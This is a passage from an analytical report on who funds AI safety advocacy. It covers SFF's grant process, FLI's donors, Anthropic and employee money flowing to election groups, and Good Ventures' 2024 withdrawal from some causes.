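The second stage gets little outside attention. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its page for the 2026 round that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so it doesn't show how many the speculators refused.

The third stage assumes that each additional dollar does less good as a group gets more money. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 points and the first dollar to group B at 5, and that for each group the value of a further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. If the recommender has $800,000 to divide, the best split is $600,000 for A and $200,000 for B. The last dollar to each group is then worth 4 points, so moving money from one to the other would gain nothing.

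The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about. This makes it easier for an unusual group to get money than if it needed the approval of most recommenders. But Tallinn helps decide who the recommenders are and how much to trust each one, and the fund says that funders "always have final say".

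In the 2025 round, six recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who might lose out from AI. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track recommended $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom recommenders more, or the Fairness recommenders may have liked fewer applications. The announcement does not give the underlying estimates that would settle the question.

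The Freedom recommenders mattered even more to advocacy groups. Five groups on SFF's list work mainly on changing laws or public opinion. They include the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls about AI, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state laws.

| Group | Total recommended | From the Main Track | From the Freedom Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $958,000 | $584,000 |
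| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $445,000 | $228,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | $12,000 | $504,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $33,000 | $331,000 |

The three Freedom recommenders supplied about 65% of the $4.9 million for these groups. The Fairness recommenders supplied $19,000, all for the Secure AI Project. Two of the Freedom recommenders were Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethics specialist Nell Watson, and the third is anonymous. In a post on thezvi about that year's grants, Mowshowitz described a focus on groups helping to "ensure AI does not kill everyone". If three other people had been the Freedom recommenders, Encode might have received almost nothing.

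MIRI's leaders, Bourgon and Soares, were Main Track recommenders in the round that funded MIRI. Almost all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, and in an earlier round recommenders could not fund a group in which they had a conflict of interest. But Bourgon and Soares could still judge the groups that compete with MIRI for money and attention. James Weldon Johnson was in a similar position at the Garland Fund.

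The round does not look like an attempt to buy one policy, since MIRI wants a worldwide halt while the Action Fund promotes American leadership in AI chips. But Tallinn's published priorities include restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, off switches and limits on its speed, and MIRI also campaigns for an off switch. Applicants can read those priorities before applying, so they have a reason to stress the parts of their work that match.

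### Does less than 3% go to advocacy?

A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, the Washington group that lost its funding, argued in 2025 that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy, based on a search of published grants. The search counted only direct advocacy, meaning the lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups typically do, and suggested a share of less than 2%. Allowing for unpublished grants, the former employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field gave a best guess of 2.5%.

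The same post estimated total AI safety spending at perhaps $800 million a year, which would put advocacy at about $20 million. The $20 million comes from multiplying two guesses, total spending and advocacy's percentage of it, so it can't be used to check the percentage.

SFF's 2025 round is a partial check on the 3% figure. The three groups in the table that mainly lobby (the Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) received about 5% of the round's money. Adding MIRI and the AI Policy Institute raises the share to 14%. But SFF gives more readily to advocacy than most funders, and it supplied only about 6% of the field's money in 2025. Its grants to all five groups amount to less than 1% of the $550 million that the digest's funders gave. For the field to reach 3%, other donors would have had to give such groups about $12 million. FLI's grant to Encode and Longview's fund for frontier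 AI would count towards that sum. The 3% figure is therefore plausible for lobbying, but probably too low for all work that tries to change laws or public opinion.

US law explains some of the imbalance. Donors get no tax deduction for a gift to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations and donor-advised funds will not give to one. A charity that put too much of its money into lobbying groups could lose its charitable status. But Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has its own 501(c)(4), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and says it can support projects that involve lobbying. Its mix of grants must therefore reflect choice as well as law.

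Since the estimate, both research and advocacy have received much more money. The four AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in 2026 total about $308 million, some of it spread over several years. They went to Resolution, Tsimerman's institute, the research group Redwood Research and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. None of the four is a lobbying group. If the digest's forecast of $1.8 billion for 2026 is right, advocacy would need about $53 million to reach 3%. MIRI received $12.9 million in new gifts early in the year. Election funds that favour stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million by early November, by Gage's count, though not all of that came from safety donors. Advocacy's share is around 3% or a little more with election spending included, but without it the share may have fallen even though advocacy received more dollars than before.

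Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington and advertised other policy jobs there, so the share of its spending that goes to advocacy may rise.

### Where FLI's money came from

The income of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows how much one gift can matter, and how soon the public record of such a gift can end. On its finances page, FLI names two large donors, Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, and says that part of Buterin's unconditional 2021 gift serves as an endowment. It also counts more than 1,800 donations since Musk's, up from over 1,500 on another version of the page.

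Public figures for particular years give a better idea of proportions:

| Year | Income | Known sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not traced | $10 million from Musk |
| 2021 | $549.5 million | Mostly Buterin |
| 2023 | $624,714 | $600,000 (96%) from one unnamed person |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | No names |

The 2021 total comes from the tax filings collected in Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*, and the 2024 total from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The 2023 figures are FLI's own, as quoted in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a critical profile from a conservative research group. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) adds $4 million from the Musk Foundation, apparently in 2021. If Buterin supplied the rest of FLI's 2021 income, his gift makes up about 95% of its income for 2021, 2023 and 2024 together and is about forty times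 as large as Musk's two gifts combined. The 1,800 donations show that many people support FLI, but it does not depend on them.

InfluenceWatch values Buterin's gift to FLI at $665.8 million, over $100 million more than FLI's total income for the year. He gave cryptocurrency, and the difference may have arisen because its price fell before FLI could sell it.

It is harder to see where the money went. At the end of 2024 the charity had total assets of only $6.35 million. It spent $16.1 million in 2021 and $17.4 million in 2024, a pace that would use up about $50 million in three years. Since FLI still describes part of the gift as an endowment, most of the money is probably now in other organisations. The $21.3 million that FLI received in 2024 may have come from them or from new donors. Germany's lobbying register holds FLI's independently audited *Financial Statements* for 2025, but an audit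 confirms totals and need not identify donors.

Buterin has had little power over FLI since 2021, because his gift that year was unconditional and he cannot threaten to withhold money FLI already has. FLI called for a pause on AI two years later. The gift also made FLI a donor with power over other groups. Encode's two AI safety funders, FLI and SFF, are closely connected through Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board.

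### Donors who fund work on present harms

Groups that work on discrimination, surveillance and jobs have different donors. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations and supports civil society groups that work on AI policy. In the United States, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, have formed Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, according to Almeida (2026). MacArthur has separately given $2 million to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

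Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Its actual grants have been smaller so far. *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy* (Cummings, 2026) reported that Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in May 2026, but the article's figures are inconsistent. It gives the total for twelve grants of $500,000 as $8 million instead of $6 million, and the three parts of the announcement add up to $21 million.

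Judging Jacob Metcalf's complaint that wealthy effective altruists crowd out other views requires this kind of comparison. Other views do get funding, but less of it, and it came later. That funding comes from ten foundations, so a group that one of them dislikes can apply to the others. This advantage shrinks when the foundations pool their money, because they then make one joint decision instead of as many as ten separate ones.

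The donors to AI safety and AI ethics hardly overlap. The digest of AI safety funders leaves out Humanity AI, which fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's observation that people in the field use a narrower idea of AI safety than the one they profess. SFF's Fairness Track is a small exception. Two of its three recommenders were Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who have written about bridging the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The round recommended $3.6 million for applications aimed only at fairness, including $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

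### What the lists leave out

Comparing funded groups with rejected ones would best separate selection from influence, but this is mostly impossible with these records. Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees, so many groups that it passes over never apply, and nobody records a rejection. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 list, which covers most of the recommendations but not all. An outsider cannot tell whether they applied, failed at the speculation stage or found no enthusiastic recommender. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) comes closest to a list of near misses because it lists recommended grants beyond those Tallinn was willing to fund, but it covers only work that recommenders liked.

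Some grant conditions are public. About 28% of the money in SFF's 2025 round depended on the recipient raising money elsewhere, and for MIRI the proportion was 87%. SFF wants these matching pledges to make groups less dependent on it, and they reward groups that appeal to several donors. Public records don't show the changes a funder requests before approving a grant or what is said at six-monthly check-ins.

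A group may also change its message to suit donors without being asked. Mowshowitz argues that repeatedly applying for money and worrying about how others will judge the work has a "severe warping effect" on it. Mowshowitz has seen the process from the donor's side and has no grant to protect, which makes the claim more credible than a complaint from a rejected applicant. But it is still a general impression, with no example of an advocacy group that changed its message.

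The lists are also incomplete. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, about twice what SFF announced that year. The digest's author could not find a total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* discloses that the fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, some of them for advocacy, between December 2024 and September 2025. But Longview offers the report on those payments only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

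Mowshowitz, who helps give away Tallinn's money, is himself supported by anonymous donors. His blog exists because of their large gifts, and he says they never try to influence what it contains. That may well be true, but readers who don't know who the donors are can't compare the donors' opinions with the blog's.

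## Money from AI companies, their staff and their investors

A group that campaigns to restrain AI companies has a conflict of interest if it depends on money from them. Some of this money comes directly from the companies, and some comes from employees giving as individuals. Several of the field's main philanthropists have also owned shares in the companies. In 2026 many of the gifts went to election campaigns, so US law required public disclosure of at least part of them.

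### Donors who backed the companies

At first the money went the other way, from a safety donor to a company. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

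The dispute over the grant is therefore partly about a board seat. The defenders have a reasonable case about the money, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later. OpenAI could evidently attract far larger sums, although this doesn't prove that it could have in 2017. The effect of the seat is harder to judge. Karnofsky held it until 2021, and OpenAI added a profit-seeking arm in that time, but outsiders don't know what he argued for in board meetings. A seat might also make a donor reluctant to fund a company's critics. Open Philanthropy funded few campaigners in those years, but few existed, and it was unsure whether regulation would help.

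The Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, went to work there in 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz also invested, so the main donors behind SFF and Good Ventures both had a financial stake in a company that some of their grantees want to stop. Moskovitz moved his shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so he should no longer gain from them personally, but the amount available for charity still depends on Anthropic's value. FLI refuses money from AI companies, but Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on its board.

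### How Public First Action is built

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, the election fund that favours lighter rules, according to Reuters' *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First mainly collects money for the other two.

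Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Journalists took this to be campaign money. Birnbaum's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, said the gift would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future. That spring, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic said it had barred any use of the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer thinks the mistake probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed that a rich company would pay for its campaigns.

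In July Anthropic gave a second $20 million. Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This restriction still allows advertisements that come close to campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him. The tax rules do not necessarily treat such an advertisement as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

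Anthropic's condition determines whose money pays for campaigning, but it may not reduce the total amount. A 501(c)(4) cannot make elections its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic's money, the other donors would have had to pay for the education work too.

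The super PACs' total from anonymous donors grew from at least $5.5 million by the spring to about $24.3 million by the end of September. The table uses Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which collects federal filings, and its page on each super PAC.

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | From Public First Action | From named Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | $3.2 million |
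| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.1 million |

Excluding about $4.4 million that the first super PAC gave to the other two, the three raised about $29.7 million. About 82% of that came through Public First Action. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, none of it was Anthropic's corporate money, though some may have come from Anthropic's staff.

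Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, far more than it has passed on. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so other donors must have supplied the remaining $60 million. With the July gift, Anthropic's share would be at most 40%. The *Public First* page on Citation Needed's campaign money tracker names Anthropic as the network's chief funder. That may be true of the nonprofit, but the filings do not support it for the super PACs.

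Transformer called it ironic that a group whose first policy priority is accountability and transparency hides its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but it can still leave voters uninformed. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Transformer's main funder also supports much of the AI safety field, which gave Transformer a reason to be lenient. Its criticism therefore carries some extra weight. Because of the secrecy, most of the network's money cannot be matched with any donor's opinions.

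Totals for the network's spending also differ widely. Its two active super PACs reported $26.4 million in advertising and other spending for or against candidates, $15 million of it on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First put its midterm total at more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The larger figure may include issue advertisements and gifts to other committees, such as $3 million for one that supported California state senator Scott Wiener.

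### Gifts from staff

Employees' gifts to super PACs are easier to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First. Among other Anthropic staff, the researcher Peter Lofgren gave about $1 million across two of the super PACs, Jan Leike gave $600,000 across all three, Shauna Kravec gave $500,000 to Public First, and Nicholas Joseph gave it $250,000. Named Anthropic staff supplied about $3.4 million, or 11% of the network's outside money. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and Todor Markov of Meta gave $100,000.

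Staff also give directly to candidates, who can spend the money on whatever their campaigns most need. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Those who gave averaged more than $12,500 each, which suggests about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

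OpenAI's staff are the more revealing case because their president, Greg Brockman, had funded the other side. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, while OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

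Some OpenAI employees also gave to Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded to oppose Leading the Future. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, counted seven current employees who had given more than $215,000 in total. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish news summary. The other six gave about $15,000 between them, so the gifts show strong commitment from one person and mild protest from a few colleagues.

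Guardrails Alliance does not depend on OpenAI's staff either. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it at its launch in June as a $5 million super PAC. Its filing a month later showed nearly $400,000 in the bank, so it had either already spent most of the $5 million or not yet received it. By November it had spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost.

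Employees' pressure on OpenAI probably had a larger effect than their donations. In May 2026 some of them asked Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its links with Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it and that it had given nothing to any super PAC. Brockman later backed out of a promised second gift of $25 million. Lovely (2026), citing internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributed this to pressure from staff. If that is right, staff pressure deprived the side employees opposed of $25 million, while their donations came to a few hundred thousand dollars.

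### The industry's own fund

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants national AI rules instead of state ones. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, an investor in OpenAI, together gave it $50 million. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, and Ron Conway, an investor who has since said he will not give again.

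Unlike Public First Action, Leading the Future discloses its donors, but it also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, whose other donors remain private. That group's director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also quotes Leading the Future and OpenAI, which both deny that the company ever paid. Leamer may have meant Brockman's personal gift to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

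The news site The Intercept found that the super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Brockman and OpenAI describe his gift as personal, and Anthropic describes its employees' gifts the same way. If Brockman's $25 million counts as OpenAI's influence, then Amodei's $1 million should count as Anthropic's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both sides. It estimates that the AI industry and its leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and it treats all of this as an effort by a few rich people to choose their own rules. That is a fair objection to how Americans pay for elections, but a single total doesn't show that the two networks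 spent much of their money against each other.

The Bores race shows how little such spending can achieve. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race. Bores lost by about four points, although his side had spent nearly twice as much. Leading the Future then kept mostly to safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First did better backing politicians who already agreed with it, such as Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado and both won seats in Congress.

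### The share listing and the money to come

These sums will look small if Anthropic's shareholders give much of their wealth to AI safety. The company went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune had reported in October that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the first-day value, each 1% of the company that the founders together own would be worth $17.5 billion, of which they would give away $14 billion under the pledge. That $14 billion is nearly eight times the $1.8 billion that the field's main funders expected to give in 2026.

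The founders have not promised this money to AI safety, and they may prefer to fund medicine or global poverty work. The shares are also volatile: they fell below the offer price within a week, then rose well above it. According to Fortune, the founders can give away their equity without losing control of the company, so they could be AI safety's largest donors and still run one of the companies the field wants to regulate. Encode and Humans in Control have rules that would require them to refuse the founders' gifts. But a founder could use a donor-advised fund to give to other groups without the public knowing.

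Employees may matter sooner than founders. In *The Flood*, an essay written a few months before the listing, Leicht expected newly rich AI staff to start looking for ways to change policy within a year. He thinks their money could do a lot of good, for example by helping 2028 presidential candidates talk sensibly about safety. But he worries that Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups able to use it, and that most of them follow the same strategy.

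Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body for AI testing. In return, it would have blocked many state AI laws, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he describes as connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. The ads left out the draft's safety rules and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

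Leicht thinks the leading groups are betting on getting a better deal by waiting and on a broad alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists. Few of those allies would give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk. He considers both bets reasonable. The danger is that donors who disagree with them have nobody else to fund. When Anthropic wanted a group to support, he writes, only a few had experienced political staff. Large groups then gain the contacts and track record that attract the next donor, while a politician who tries a different compromise can expect hostile advertisements.

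Leicht fears what this report calls a survival effect and a chilling effect, with the chilling effect reaching politicians as well as groups. His evidence is one draft bill, which he admits he liked and thinks was unlikely to pass anyway. New groups have also appeared quickly when money was available. Guardrails Alliance and Humans in Control both started in 2026, and McCarthy and Zald would expect more to follow as sympathisers grow richer.

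Leicht's remedy is for Washington groups to reflect the beliefs of donors and experts much more faithfully, so that each donor can find a group that fits. This would give politicians more proposals to choose from, but it would also make the range of views in Washington depend even more on what AI company employees believe.

### Does the money soften what groups ask for?

Critics suspect that this money influences what advocacy groups support, and an example shows why. Suppose an Anthropic engineer holds $5 million in shares and plans to give half of it to an advocacy group. If the group wins a disclosure law that barely affects the share price, it still gets about $2.5 million. If it wins a halt that cuts the price by 80%, it gets $500,000, and the engineer's remaining shares also fall from $2.5 million to $500,000. Both are financially better off with the milder law, though a donor who expects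 a catastrophe might accept the loss.

The groups' actual demands do not line up neatly with their sources of money.

| Group | Money linked to AI companies | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Transparency and safety standards, no federal override of state laws without stronger safeguards |
| MIRI | $10 million from Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor | International halt |
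| Humans in Control | Accepts gifts from ordinary staff but not from founders or top executives | Verifiable agreement not to build AI that people cannot control |
| Encode | Refuses gifts from corporations and from executives of top AI companies | State and federal laws such as SB 53 |

MIRI wants a ban, the policy that would hurt Anthropic most, yet an early investor in Anthropic paid for much of MIRI's work in 2026. Encode takes no corporate money and asks for rules similar to Public First Action's. If money from AI companies were the main reason groups make moderate demands, Encode should be asking for stricter rules. But the table has only four groups, and they differ in many other ways. It can't include ControlAI, although ControlAI also wants a ban, because ControlAI names no donors.

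Public First Action, the one group with a large corporate gift, asks for nothing that its donor, Anthropic, opposes. It seems more likely that Anthropic chose a group it already agreed with than that the money changed the group's positions. When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) listed the policy priorities the two shared, including export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group was only a few months old, so there is hardly any earlier record to compare. Its leaders are former politicians, who may favour moderate rules because they think Congress could pass them.

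Still, a group that donors select can have narrower views than the public it addresses. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% did not. The best-funded safety group in the congressional elections did not campaign for such a pause.

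Anthropic's position has become stricter since its first gift. In February it mainly asked for transparency and for rules on the nearest dangers. In July it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wants governments to stop rivals from training their models on its models' answers. That would help Anthropic commercially, so critics can cite it when they say the company uses safety to hold back competitors. The power to block releases fits that criticism less well, because it would apply to Anthropic too. Even the July proposals concern only the release of dangerous models, while MIRI wants nobody to build them.

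Donors usually say they give because they are worried about AI. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of work on reducing AI's harms would be wasted without guardrails to hold companies accountable. Cohen said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's spending in Washington. Some donors acted on their worries before they had this much money to give. Leike, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and said publicly that safety had lost out to new products.

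The pattern of gifts supports this only in part. OpenAI's staff gave money against a cause that the company's president had funded, which is hard to explain as loyalty or self-interest. Anthropic's staff supplied about 90% of what named AI company employees gave to the Public First network. That could be because worried people choose to work at Anthropic, because its staff have become richer, or because the campaign suits their employer. Their gifts so far are not enough to distinguish these explanations, since worry and self-interest would both lead them to support the same group. Large gifts from Anthropic's staff to groups that want a halt would be much better evidence of worry, because a halt would reduce the donors' own wealth.

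## When a major donor changed its mind: Good Ventures, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures, then the largest source of AI safety grants, withdrew from several kinds of work. A donor's withdrawal can reveal more about whether money affects a group's beliefs than a new gift from a donor who already agrees with the group, because the group has to decide whether to keep its position without the money. Dustin Moskovitz answered critics at length on a public forum, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most decisions by wealthy donors.

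Social scientists call an event like this a natural experiment, meaning a change that no researcher arranged but that allows a comparison of before and after. It is a flawed one for studying the groups that Good Ventures dropped, because the foundation chose which groups to drop partly by their subjects and associations. The groups it kept are more useful to study, because they had watched others lose funding and knew it could happen to them.

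### What Good Ventures left

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that it had expanded so quickly that its leaders could not give each area enough time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, put its giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year. By that estimate, the exits were worth less than $30 million a year.

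Good Ventures stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. Staff would now face a higher bar for grants that might take up the foundation's limited attention.

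Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern, often called "digital minds" work. Forum readers worked out others, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The research group Rethink Priorities lost a donor that had supported much of its work for 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised to support its insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

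Little of this was AI advocacy. The dispute reached AI groups because Habryka said Good Ventures had done more than stop funding some subjects. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, works on AI safety. Habryka said Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to it, even though Good Ventures still funded AI safety. He described the policy as a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz answered that he had first tried a more precise approach, and that "broad strokes" were necessary because he could not know every grantee. Habryka found this reasonable as a description but not as a policy.

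Under such a policy, a group that does good AI work can still lose its grant because of whom it hosts or what else it studies. Percentages of past giving do not measure that risk. A policy group that never received money for any of the abandoned subjects might still avoid them to be safe.

### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Many commenters concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He partly agreed at first, then took that back because readers had treated public relations as his only reason. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were scarcer than money, and that each new area used some of all four.

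For example, his political work that year had made him anxious about retribution. He thought insect welfare might be worth funding, but he was not convinced that it should displace work on chickens, cows or pigs, and preferred to leave it to someone who felt strongly about it. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers, as in the *Terminator* films, when catastrophe could happen in many other ways. This last reason directly concerns advocacy because it is a judgement about how the public will hear the case for AI safety.

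Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported. He no longer wanted to learn that someone he loathed had been given a platform and then discover that "I paid for the platform". Commenters linked such remarks to Manifest, a 2024 conference at Lightcone's venue that was criticized for having attendees with racist views. Moskovitz objected to the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", judging an idea separately from its context and its holder's other opinions. He thought this made room for people on the fringe, even in spaces that belonged to others.

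One reader suggested that Moskovitz give a large sum to an independent body, which could fund unusual work without involving him. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him that critics would blame him anyway. As an example, he said that people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and explaining this publicly had helped only a little.

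These reasons are consistent with selection, since a donor may stop funding work he does not believe in. One commenter thought it healthier for each area to find supporters who did believe in it. But Moskovitz also chose to explain less. He said he would be "less legible" because people used additional information to attack him. Grantees who don't know the limits have to guess, and cautious ones will stay well inside them.

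### Habryka's charge

Later in 2024, in a LessWrong discussion about whether Open Philanthropy could be trusted on AI safety, Habryka made a broader accusation about somewhat deceptive image management. He called it speculation and said he was more likely than usual to be wrong on this subject, but he was quite confident of the general trend.

He claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. Policy groups would therefore avoid working with conservatives, since they might lose all their funding if they did. He said Open Philanthropy could not state this rule without embarrassing Moskovitz, so grantees would have to infer it, and those who didn't would receive less money or none. He thought the same applied to people who said strange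 or controversial things.

This claim is about a chilling effect, which would leave almost no written evidence even if it were real. Habryka had several sources for it, including an email about his own funding and conversations with people at or close to Open Philanthropy. Most readers can't check those conversations. He also had reasons to be angry, since Lightcone had lost its grants.

Habryka also believed that almost nobody who had founded or shaped the field could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. Within hours he added exceptions, including the researcher Carl Shulman and the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided the money because of conflicts of interest. He guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research would be refused. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Redwood one of its largest AI safety grants, and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10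 million. Both gifts came after Good Ventures had relaxed its limits, so he may have been right in 2024, but they show that early ties to the rationalists did not permanently exclude an organisation.

In April 2025 he repeated his main argument on a podcast. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024. He also said that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

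### An "intellectual monoculture"

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion distrusted Open Philanthropy for different reasons. This person thought it had an "intellectual monoculture" that pressured people to stay in line. In their view, members of its circle had to check with one another before they acted, and the circle criticised action much more readily than inaction. The commenter did not mind if Open Philanthropy avoided parts of the rationalist community or played some politics.

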